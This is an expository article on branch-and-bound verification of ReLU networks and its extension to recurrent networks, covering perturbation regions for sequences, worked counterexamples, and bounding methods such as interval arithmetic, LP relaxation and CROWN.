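# Branch-and-Bound Verification of Neural Networks and Its Extension to Recurrent Networks

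## What is being verified, and the ideas the method rests on

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given region, or finding an input in that region for which it doesn't. The region normally contains infinitely many inputs, such as every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. One of the main verification methods is branch and bound, which optimisation researchers have used since 1960. A branch-and-bound verifier computes conservative limits on the outputs the network can produce over the region. If those limits are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, the verifier divides the problem into cases and computes new limits for each. The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN won the 2026 round of the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026,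 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

Most of this work deals with feedforward networks, which treat each input separately. Recurrent networks read a sequence item by item and carry information forward, which suits them to speech recognition and translation. Researchers began verifying them later, and the length of the sequence adds to the difficulty.

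### Feedforward networks, recurrent networks and unrolling

A feedforward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer (one between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies an activation function to the pre-activation and passes the result on. The verification literature deals mostly with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs is piecewise linear. Once we know which side of zero every pre-activation lies on, the network reduces to a single linear function.

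Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons as their running example:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad b=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2),\qquad y=-a-b.$$

Both inputs range over [−2, 2]. The two pre-activations are always negatives of each other, so at most one neuron has a nonzero output at a time, and the network computes −|x₁ + x₂|.

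A recurrent network has in addition a hidden state, a list of numbers that it keeps between one evaluation and the next. A time step is one position in the input sequence. At time step t the network reads the input x_t and combines it with the hidden state left over from step t − 1:

$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W x_t+U h_{t-1}+c),\qquad h_0=0.$$

The weights W and U and the bias c are the same at every time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives a very small example with one hidden neuron and all weights equal to 1, so that h_t = ReLU(x_t + h_{t−1}). The inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the hidden states 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. This network outputs its hidden state at every step. A many-to-one classifier processes the whole sequence before producing one score per class from the last hidden state, as when a network identifies the speaker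 of a recording. Other recurrent cells, of which the LSTM is the best known, add gates that multiply numbers together, and these products need separate treatment.

For a sequence of known length T, we can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by unrolling it. Unrolling makes one copy of the cell for each time step and connects the hidden neurons of each copy to the next copy with the weights U. The unrolled network takes the whole sequence as one long input and gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so any verifier for feedforward networks applies to it in principle. However, according to Jacoby and colleagues, unrolling adds (T − 1)·n neurons to a network with n memory units (their name for the places that store the hidden state), and practical sequences can be hundreds of steps long. They concluded that unrolling suits only small networks and short sequences.

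### Why testing cannot settle the question

A test checks the network's output on one input, so any number of tests covers only finitely many points of an infinite region. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", which also applies to neural networks.

An adversarial attack searches for failures instead of testing inputs at random. It starts somewhere in the region and uses the network's gradient to repeatedly move the input in the direction that most harms the correct answer. Attacks are very good at finding failures, but they can stop at a point where every small move favors the correct answer, while a real failure sits elsewhere. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built networks with such hidden failures. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at certain chosen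 inputs inside the permitted region and to resist attacks everywhere else, then discarded every planted failure that a stronger attack could find. This left 26 networks with 206 counterexamples. Ordinary training probably does not hide failures this well, but someone who has only the results of an attack cannot tell whether their network has hidden failures.

### Reachable sets and over-approximations

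A verifier works with sets of values so that it can reason about all allowed inputs at once. The reachable set is the set of all outputs (or, for a recurrent network, all hidden states at a given time step) that the network can produce from those inputs. If we knew this set exactly, we could verify the network by checking whether the set contains a forbidden output. But a network with n ReLU neurons may have as many as 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, each with its own linear function, so computing the set exactly usually takes too much computation. Verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some points the network cannot produce.

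The network of Bunel and colleagues shows how bounding neurons one at a time can go wrong. Suppose y must stay above −5, so the forbidden region is −5 and below. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so the reachable set runs from −4 to 0 and stays at least 1 away from the forbidden region. Bounded separately, neurons a and b each lie between 0 and 4, which puts y = −a − b between −8 and 0. This range includes the forbidden values from −8 to −5. But y could equal −8 only if a and b were both 4, which would require x₁ + x₂ to be 4 and −4 at once. The calculation includes outputs that no input produces because it treats the two neurons as independent.

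If the long bar had stopped short of −5, that would have proved the requirement, because the true set lies inside the bar. The overlap doesn't show whether the requirement holds, since it can come from a real failure or, as here, from a loose bound.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property, true or false. A verifier that computes one over-approximation and stops is sound but not complete, and it cannot settle the example above. An adversarial attack can refute a property but never prove one. Bunel and colleagues classify methods that can only refute properties as "unsound", so the word does not always mean that a tool returns false proofs. Soundness here describes the method, and a program that implements a sound method may still contain mistakes.

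### Turning a property into the sign of a minimum

Most published experiments concern robustness to small perturbations. We take an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, with correct class k, and allow every coordinate of the input to move by at most ε. Let C be the region of all inputs within these limits. The network assigns each class i a score f_i(x) and chooses the class with the highest one. It is robust on C if class k beats every other class at every point of C. The lead of class k over its closest rival is the margin,

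$$m(x)=\min_{i\neq k}\bigl(f_k(x)-f_i(x)\bigr),$$

and the network is robust exactly when

$$\min_{x\in C} m(x)>0.$$

A score difference is a weighted sum of outputs, with weights 1 and −1, so we can append it to the network as one more layer. The enlarged network has a single output, the margin, and the verifier checks whether the minimum of that output over the region is positive. If it is, the property holds by at least that minimum throughout the region. If the minimum is negative or zero, the input that attains it is a counterexample, an allowed input for which the property fails.

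The same construction works for any linear requirement on the outputs, cᵀf(x) > b. Bunel and colleagues append a layer with weights c and bias −b. In their example, this layer outputs y + 5, which has a minimum of 1. If several requirements must all hold, they take the minimum of the resulting values, and if any one of them is enough, they take the maximum. Max-pooling layers can compute both.

Verification usually requires only the sign of the minimum, not its exact value. Any lower bound above zero proves the property, however loose the bound, and a single input with m(x) ≤ 0 refutes it. A verifier normally both computes lower bounds and searches for such inputs.

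With a recurrent classifier the input x is a whole sequence and C sets limits at each time step; at how many steps an adversary may change the input is part of the property. The one-neuron network of Jacoby and colleagues, read at its last step, is too easy to show much, because each input reaches the output along a single path and neuron-by-neuron bounds are exact. With two hidden neurons, p and q, this is no longer so. Let

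$$p_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-q_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t+p_{t-1}),\qquad p_0=q_0=0,$$

and let the network read two inputs and then choose between class A, with score q₂ + 0.5, and class B, with score p₂. Unrolled, it is a feedforward network with four ReLUs:

$$p_1=q_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad p_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-q_1),\qquad q_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+p_1).$$

On the sequence (0, 0) class A wins by 0.5 to 0. Does it still win if both inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1? The margin is

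$$m=q_2+0.5-p_2,$$

and a short argument shows that it never falls below 0.5. Neither p₁ nor q₁ can be negative, so x₂ + p₁ is at least as large as x₂ − q₁. ReLU preserves that order, which makes q₂ at least as large as p₂. The property is therefore true. A general-purpose verifier has to arrive at this by calculation, and the calculation is awkward because x₂ reaches the margin along two paths, one that raises it and one that lowers it.

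### The branch-and-bound idea

Branch and bound starts with the undivided problem, called the root problem, and uses an over-approximation to compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If not, the verifier looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the problem into subproblems that together cover every allowed input. It can cut the input region in two, or it can take one ReLU neuron and treat "pre-activation at least zero" and "pre-activation at most zero" as separate cases. Within each case that neuron is linear, so the bound usually improves. The verifier discards each subproblem whose bound is positive and splits the rest again, until none is left or it finds a counterexample. In the network of Bunel and colleagues, one split is enough to prove the property. When x₁ + x₂ is at least zero, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so y is at least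 −4. The other case gives the same bound by symmetry, so y is above −5 in both. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) first showed that several verifiers that looked quite different were all instances of this scheme.

Before it splits, the verifier computes intermediate bounds, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each neuron's pre-activation. If both have the same sign, the neuron is already linear over the region and does not need splitting. If l is below zero and u above it, the neuron is *unstable*, and splitting it fixes the ReLU to one linear piece in each subproblem. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each remaining subproblem is linear and a standard solver can decide it exactly, so branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks.

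A run can end in three ways. The verifier may prove the property, falsify it with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once, or return "unknown". Ladner and colleagues define a competition instance as a property, a network and a timeout, so even a complete method can time out without an answer. An unknown result is not evidence that the network is unsafe or that it is nearly safe. In the competition's format, the specification file describes a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means that none exists and the property holds.

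### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always did it in time polynomial in the network's size would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider impossible. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because an algorithm only has to guess which side of zero each pre-activation falls on. Branch and bound works through these same choices. NP-hardness describes the worst case, but it does not depend on extremely precise weights. Soltanalian (2026), in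 *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved under a standard assumption that some networks remain hard to verify after small random noise is added to every weight. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Each split of a neuron can double the number of subproblems, so n unstable neurons can lead to 2ⁿ of them. This exponential growth is a property of the search tree, and since October 2026 it is no longer presumed to limit every algorithm. That month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis, including one for ReLU networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), are therefore no longer supported. The refutation has not made verifiers faster. In *Lowered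 crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculates that the proved running time of one of the new algorithms, even after improvements, beats older methods only above about 2⁴²⁰ clauses in a favourable case.

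## Stating the property: which time steps may be perturbed, and by how much

A proof of robustness covers only the inputs in the region C. For a single photograph, the usual region is defined by one number, ε, the most that any pixel may change. For a sequence, we must also decide whether the adversary controls one time step or all of them, and whether the limit applies to each step separately or to the sequence as a whole. These choices can change the answer from "robust" to "not robust" for the same network and ε.

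### The possible regions

Let x̂ = (x̂_1, …, x̂_T) be the clean sequence. The input at each step is usually a list of numbers, such as a slice of an image, so we need a norm to measure how far it has moved. The l_∞ norm of a change is the largest change in any coordinate, the l_2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The l_p ball of radius ε around x̂_t contains every input within distance ε of it:

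$$B_p(\hat x_t,\varepsilon)=\{x:\|x-\hat x_t\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If we know which step t the adversary can reach, for example because one sensor reading is suspect, the region is

$$C_t=\{x: x_t\in B_p(\hat x_t,\varepsilon),\ x_s=\hat x_s\text{ for all }s\neq t\}.$$

More often the adversary may pick the step. A one-step perturbation of this kind gives a union of T sets:

$$C_{\text{one}}=C_1\cup C_2\cup\dots\cup C_T.$$

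A verifier can handle the union with T separate runs, one for each step. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), an early verifier for recurrent networks, uses text to motivate perturbing a single step. The least noticeable attack on a sentence may be the one that changes the fewest words, so it matters how hard it is to change the network's answer by altering one word. If the adversary may pick any two steps, the union has T(T − 1)/2 members, or 190 for a sequence of 20 steps.

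An all-step perturbation lets the adversary move every input at once, each within its own ball. The region is then a product of balls:

$$C_{\text{all}}=B_p(\hat x_1,\varepsilon)\times B_p(\hat x_2,\varepsilon)\times\dots\times B_p(\hat x_T,\varepsilon).$$

Ko and colleagues compare equal radii at every step to camera noise, which affects all frames alike. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020) consider it generally more natural to assume that an adversary can perturb the entire input, and recent work mostly makes the same assumption. Lin, Chen and colleagues (*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, 2025) put an interval of ±ε around the whole sequence for images, speech and text. Lin and Hong (*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, 2026) use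 l_2 balls of equal radius at every step for images cut into sequences and for pen strokes.

The radii need not be equal. With a separate ε_t for each step, the region becomes

$$C_{\text{unequal}}=B_p(\hat x_1,\varepsilon_1)\times\dots\times B_p(\hat x_T,\varepsilon_T).$$

A radius of zero leaves a step unperturbed, so this formula also covers perturbations limited to a single known step or any known group of steps. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, use separate bounds for sensor noise in networks that estimate a battery's charge or a turbine engine's remaining life. They perturb one or all of the measurements, at one time step or at every step. They set the noise as a percentage of each reading, which is a poor fit for a sensor whose error has a fixed size, because readings near zero hardly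 change.

Finally, the adversary may have one budget for the whole sequence:

$$C_{\text{budget}}=\Bigl\{x:\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t-\hat x_t\|_p^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

The perturbation can be confined to one step or spread over many. For p = ∞, this region equals C_all, because the largest change anywhere is at most ε exactly when the largest change at each step is. For any other p, it lies between C_one and C_all.

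A per-step radius limits the change at each time step, whereas a budget limits the total change across the sequence. If each of T steps changes by ε in the l_p norm, the total change is T^(1/p)·ε, which Ko and colleagues give as the overall distortion their proofs allow. They certified LSTMs that read handwritten MNIST digits in slices. With 32 hidden units, the average l_2 radius per step fell from 0.232 with 4 slices to 0.059 with 14. The overall distortion fell from about 0.46 to 0.22, so much of the apparent loss comes from dividing the image into more pieces. With 4 slices, the certified region contains some changes of size 0.46, but it excludes those that put the whole change into one slice. The proof therefore guarantees a whole-sequence budget of only 0.232.

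A property can also cover a range of sequence lengths. *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial for the verification tool NNV, describes taking the union of the reachable sets over every length from the minimum to the maximum.

None of these regions links the change at one step to the change at the next. A miscalibrated sensor adds roughly the same error at every step. C_all contains the sequences such a sensor produces, but also sequences in which the error jumps from +ε to −ε between steps. A proof over C_all therefore covers the miscalibrated sensor, but a counterexample may depend on a jump that the sensor would not make. Lin and Hong list temporally correlated noise among the conditions that could change their results.

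### Word embeddings

Networks read words as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. The set of words is finite, so nearly every point in a ball around an embedding corresponds to no word. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) certify classifiers of film and restaurant reviews against an adversary who can move every word's embedding by up to 0.03 in each coordinate. They acknowledge that this doesn't extend to discrete changes such as swapping words or inserting characters. A proof over the ball covers a swapped word only if the new word's embedding lies inside it. Someone with a list of likely substitutes can check that directly, and should probably do so before describing a network as robust to synonyms.

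The embeddings inside the region may also have the wrong meaning. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls this problem the embedding gap and illustrates it with sentence embeddings for a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human or a robot. If the embedding function places some other sentence among these questions, a verifier may prove that the network treats everything in the region as such a question, which guarantees a wrong answer on the misplaced sentence. These cases are hard to find by inspection because the embedding function has no inverse that turns a point back into a sentence. Conversely, a small ball around a known sentence may be easy to verify but contain no other sentence that a user would type.

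### Overlapping audio windows

For audio, Ryou and colleagues bound the noise on the raw signal, before any processing. They measure it in decibels relative to the recording:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|s_i|},$$

where s is the signal and δ the noise. At −80 dB, the largest noise sample is one ten-thousandth of the largest signal sample. The same decibel limit therefore permits more noise on a loud recording than on a quiet one.

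In one experiment on recordings of spoken digits, Ryou and colleagues cut the signal into windows of 256 samples, starting a new window every 200 samples. The network reads a processed frame from each window rather than the raw signal. Neighbouring windows share 56 samples, and noise on any of these changes two frames. A product of independent balls around the processed frames would ignore this overlap and include pairs of frames that no recording can produce. One-step perturbation makes even less physical sense, because an adversary who wanted to change one frame in the middle of the recording without changing its neighbours could alter only the 144 samples that belong to no other window.

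Ryou and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the region on the raw signal and carrying linear bounds through the processing, which squares the frequency components and later takes logarithms. When they used plain intervals for the squares and logarithms instead, the share of recordings they could certify fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. Plain intervals discard relations within each frame as well as between frames, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the overlap. But at −80 dB, most of the successful proofs depended on information that is lost when frames are treated as independent.

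### Certifying one step at a time

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size ε for which the verifier proves the answer unchanged. Ko and colleagues find it by raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. In two experiments, they find a separate radius for each time step, holding all other inputs at their clean values.

Ko and colleagues tested LSTMs that recognise digits from pen strokes. Each input records how far the pen has moved since the previous point. They computed an l_2 radius for every point and drew the results as heat maps. In an example of the digit 1, the starting point had a fairly large radius, which they took to mean that where a person begins the stroke matters little. Later points generally had larger radii than earlier ones. They explained that changing one movement shifts everything drawn after it, so an early change distorts more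 of the digit. In an example of the digit 4, points near the end of the first stroke and the start of the second had small radii.

The other experiment used LSTMs that classify questions by the kind of answer expected. Each step is a word, and the radius is a distance in embedding space. Ko and colleagues underlined the three words with the smallest radii, which included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. They found this consistent with human judgement and suggested that the radii could help identify important words. Their evidence is a set of example sentences, and they don't report how often the pattern holds over the whole dataset.

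A large certified radius guarantees robustness, but a small one may mean either that the network is sensitive at that step or that the verifier's bounds are loose there. Ryou and colleagues repeated the per-step measurement on ten digit images, each cut into seven slices, with POPQORN and two versions of their own verifier. All three certified smaller radii for the early slices. They attribute this to approximation error, since an error made at slice 1 passes through every later step before it reaches the output. Their verifiers also certified larger radii than POPQORN across all the slices on the same network, so POPQORN's small radii were partly due to loose bounds.

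This is a competing explanation for the trend in the pen strokes. It can't fully explain the trend, because the starting point of the 1 had a large radius even though its error travels furthest. But a user can test whether a step is truly sensitive by attacking it as well. If a change slightly larger than the certified radius flips the answer, the step is sensitive. If the attack needs a much larger change, the step may or may not be sensitive. The gap can be wide. On the 4-slice LSTM with all steps perturbed, the average certified radius was 0.232, while the attack needed an average change of 1.33.

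### Why one-step proofs do not add up

Zhang and colleagues prove that certifying each time step separately does not guarantee that the network is robust when all steps may be perturbed together. Each C_t is a subset of C_all because a clean input lies inside its own ball, so the union C_one is also a subset of C_all. If there are at least two steps and the radius is above zero, C_one is a *proper* subset, because a sequence with changes at every step belongs to C_all but not to C_one. A network that is robust on C_all is therefore robust on C_one, but the reverse need not hold.

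If we allowed ten values at each of 20 steps, perturbing a single step would give about 200 sequences, while perturbing all the steps would give 10²⁰. The larger region also loosens the verifier's linear bounds, which led Zhang and colleagues to develop a tighter over-approximation called InterZono.

They also tested whether training against perturbations of one time step helps when all steps are perturbed. They trained some networks with Cert-RNN, an existing method for making networks easier to certify, and others with a version of POPQORN that they had modified for the same purpose. They then tried to certify these networks with all steps perturbed by up to 0.03. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units on film reviews, they certified 0.41% of reviews after ordinary training, 0.69% after training with Cert-RNN, 0.97% after training with the modified POPQORN, and 65.29% after training directly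 against all-step perturbations.

The low figures mix true failures with proofs that the verifier could not find, so the attack results are a useful check. The POPQORN-trained network classified 74.77% of the clean reviews correctly. Under a strong all-step attack it still got 30.11% right, almost the same as the 30.32% for ordinary training. On this network, at least, one-step training bought no measurable protection. (Zhang and colleagues describe POPQORN as a one-step method. That fits the stroke and question experiments, but Ko and colleagues derived its bounds with every step perturbed.)

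To support the second half of the theorem, Zhang and colleagues argue that the sequences in C_all but outside C_one remain unchecked, so some of them could be counterexamples. We can show that such counterexamples exist using a network with only two hidden units that withstands every one-step change but fails when two steps change together.

### A worked example

Take a recurrent network with hidden units a and b, one number as input at each step, and

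$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_0=b_0=0.$$

Written out, the update is

$$a_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-a_{t-1}+b_{t-1}),\qquad b_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-1).$$

The network reads two inputs and outputs the margin F = a₂ − 1. Unrolled, the part that affects F is

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\quad b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-1),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-a_1+b_1),\quad F=a_2-1.$$

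The clean input is (0, 2.6), which gives a₁ = b₁ = 0, a₂ = 2.6 and F = 1.6. The adversary may change each input by up to 1, so x₁ ranges over [−1, 1] and x₂ over [1.6, 3.6]. The property is that F > 0 throughout this region.

The input x₁ affects the second step only through −a₁ + b₁. This term is 0 while x₁ is negative. Between 0 and 0.5 only a₁ is active, so the term falls to −0.5. Above 0.5, b₁ is also active and grows twice as fast as a₁, so the term rises back to 0 at x₁ = 1. The worst x₁ is therefore 0.5, and the worst x₂ is its smallest value, 1.6. Together they give a₂ = 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and a true minimum of F = 0.1, so the property is true. A verifier will still fail to prove it if its lower bound is 0.1 or more below this minimum.

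Now replace the "minus 1" in the output with "minus 1.3". Every margin in the region drops by 0.3, and the answer depends on which region we chose:

| What the adversary may do | Lowest margin | Example (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Change step 1 only, by up to 1 | 0.8 | (0.5, 2.6) |
| Change step 2 only, by up to 1 | 0.3 | (0, 1.6) |
| Add the same error, up to 1 in size, to both steps | 0.3 | (−1, 1.6) |
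| Spend an l_1 budget of 1 across both steps | 0.3 | (0, 1.6) |
| Change step 1 by up to 1 and step 2 by up to 0.7 | 0.1 | (0.5, 1.9) |
| Spend an l_2 budget of 1 across both steps | −0.07 | (0.5, 1.73) |
| Change each step by up to 1 | −0.2 | (0.5, 1.6) |

The network is robust to any one-step perturbation of size 1, with a margin of at least 0.3, but (0.5, 1.6) is an all-step counterexample, as the theorem allows. Testing can easily miss this counterexample. The margin is at least 0.3 at all four corners of the region, where both inputs take their extreme values, because the damage at step 1 is greatest halfway between 0 and 1.

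The exact radii show the same thing. No change to x₁ alone, however large, makes the margin negative. The property holds for any radius below 1.3 when only x₂ may change, but only for radii below 0.8 when both may change.

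## Bounding the output before any splitting

In the last section's example, the margin F has a true minimum of 0.1, so a verifier needs a tight lower bound to prove F > 0 without splitting. Write s for the step-1 input, which ranges over [−1, 1], while x₂ ranges over [1.6, 3.6]. The unrolled network is

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(s),\quad b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-a_1+b_1),\quad F=a_2-1.$$

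All the standard bounding methods give sound bounds on F, but none gives a lower bound above zero as long as it treats each neuron separately. They still matter because branch and bound runs one of them again on every subproblem.

### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method, interval arithmetic or interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and passes them forward through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie between l and u, its pre-activations Wx + c lie between

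$$W_+l+W_-u+c\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_+u+W_-l+c,$$

where W₊ contains the positive weights and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. ReLU never reverses an order, so we can apply it to both limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, a₁ lies between 0 and 1. The pre-activation 2s − 1 lies between −3 and 1, so b₁ also lies between 0 and 1. The pre-activation of a₂ is then at least 1.6 − 1 + 0 = 0.6 and at most 3.6 − 0 + 1 = 4.6, which gives F ≥ −0.4.

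As in the network of Bunel and colleagues, computing a separate range for each neuron ignores the dependence between neurons. To reach −0.4, the network would need a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0, but a₁ is 1 only when s is 1, and then b₁ is 1 as well. Dependence is lost in the same way at every later layer or time step, and the errors build up.

Interval bounds are usually too loose to prove much about a network unless it was trained with them. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, included the interval bound in the training objective, so the weights adapted until the bound was tight. The resulting networks had better verified accuracy than networks trained with more sophisticated bounds.

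### The triangle relaxation and its linear program

We get a tighter bound if we keep the relation between a neuron's pre-activation z and its output y. For an unstable neuron with intermediate bounds l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU runs from (l, 0) to the origin and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle:

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

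Stable neurons need no relaxation. If we replace every unstable ReLU with these three inequalities and keep the linear layers as they are, minimising the margin becomes a linear program (LP), which standard software can solve exactly. Bunel and colleagues attribute this relaxation to the verifier Planet. The verifier Reluplex instead uses the flat limit y ≤ u, which is looser than the slanted line.

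The slanted line is what helps on their own two-neuron network, where intervals gave y ≥ −8. The upper lines are a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. When we add them the inputs cancel, leaving a + b ≤ 4 and therefore y ≥ −4. That is the exact minimum, and it proves y > −5 without a split. (Bunel and colleagues print −3 for this bound, which must be a slip, because the input (2, 2) gives −4.)

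The recurrent example is less fortunate. We already know that the pre-activation of a₂ is at least 0.6, so a₂ is stable and F = x₂ − a₁ + b₁ − 1 exactly. To make F small, the linear program takes x₂ = 1.6, the largest a₁ that the triangle allows and the smallest b₁:

$$F\ge 0.6-\frac{s+1}{2}+\max(0,\,2s-1).$$

The right-hand side falls until s = 0.5 and rises after that, so the bound is −0.15. At s = 0.5, the program uses a₁ = 0.75, while the real network has a₁ = 0.5. Both have b₁ = 0, so the entire gap of 0.25 between the bound and the true minimum comes from the upper line of a₁.

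The triangle has area |l|u/2, so if both intermediate bounds are twice as far from zero as they need to be, the triangle has four times the area.

### Passing linear bounds backward

Linear programs are slow to solve for large networks, and the usual solvers cannot make good use of a GPU. A faster method keeps only one line below each unstable ReLU and one above it:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

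With a single line on each side, we can find the bound by substitution. Start at the output and suppose we have reached a ReLU layer with outputs y_j, where we know that the margin is at least ΣA_j y_j + c. If A_j is positive, a small y_j makes the margin small, so we replace y_j with its lower line. If A_j is negative, a large y_j makes the margin small, so we use the upper line. This gives a bound in terms of the layer's pre-activations, which are exact linear functions of the layer before. We repeat the procedure until only the inputs are left:

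$$m(x)\ge A_0x+c_0\quad\text{for all }x\in C.$$

Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced this method as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). The verifier DeepPoly, published in 2019, uses the same relaxation. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, is the special case in which the two lines are parallel.

We can also propagate linear bounds forward, from the input to the output, as *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Going backward has an advantage when a neuron affects the output along several paths, because we add up its coefficients before choosing a line. A forward pass may use the neuron's upper line on one path and its lower line on another, even though the neuron has only one value.

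The final step is to minimise a linear function over the input region. For an l_p ball of radius ε around x₀, the answer is

$$A_0x_0+c_0-\varepsilon\|A_0\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. For an l_∞ ball, it is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and for an l₂ ball, it is their Euclidean norm. With an all-step perturbation, each time step has its own coefficient block A_t and radius ε_t, so we subtract Σε_t‖A_t‖_q. If the adversary may change any one step but no others, we subtract only the largest of these terms. A single run can therefore cover all T choices of step, but its intermediate bounds must hold for every choice, so they may be looser than those from T separate runs.

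In the example, a₁ has coefficient −1 and gets its upper line, while b₁ has coefficient 1 and gets its lower line:

$$F\ge x_2-\frac{s+1}{2}+\alpha(2s-1)-1=x_2+\left(2\alpha-\tfrac12\right)s-1.5-\alpha.$$

The minimum over the region is

$$0.1-\alpha-\left|2\alpha-\tfrac12\right|.$$

CROWN normally chooses α from the neuron's own limits. It takes α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For b₁ the limits are −3 and 1, so α is 0 and the bound is −0.4, the same as with intervals.

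Fast-Lin would have given a better bound here, −0.15, because its lower line has the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l) = 1/4. But CROWN's rule is better on average in the published tests. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues report an average certified l_∞ radius of 0.00997 for CROWN and 0.00823 for Fast-Lin. CROWN took 3.6 seconds per image on one CPU core, compared with 1.5 for Fast-Lin.

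### Getting the intermediate bounds

Each of these relaxations requires l and u for every unstable neuron, so the verifier must work through the network in order. The pre-activations in the first layer are linear functions of the input, so their bounds are exact. The verifier then bounds each pre-activation in the next layer from below and above as if it were the network's output, using the relaxations it has already built. It relaxes that layer and moves on to the next. In an unrolled recurrent network, this means working through the time steps from first to last.

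For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's total running time as O(m²n³). The time is quadratic in m because CROWN makes a separate pass back to the input to bound each layer. An unrolled network has at least one layer per time step, so doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples CROWN's running time but only doubles the time needed to compute interval bounds.

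A verifier can also use different methods for different neurons. In the example, intervals are enough to prove that a₂ is stable. Other neurons may need a method that takes much more computation. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes how α,β-CROWN used mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU exactly with a yes-or-no variable, to tighten as many intermediate bounds as the time limit allowed. It bounded the remaining neurons with a faster method on a GPU.

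Loose bounds at one layer give a loose relaxation, which gives loose bounds at the next, so errors in early layers affect all the later ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) warn in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this can be a particular problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones.

### Optimising the lower slopes

The bound is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1, so we are free to choose the slopes that give the best final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this with gradient ascent, in a method now known as α-CROWN:

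$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\min_{x\in C}\;\bigl(A_0(\alpha)x+c_0(\alpha)\bigr).$$

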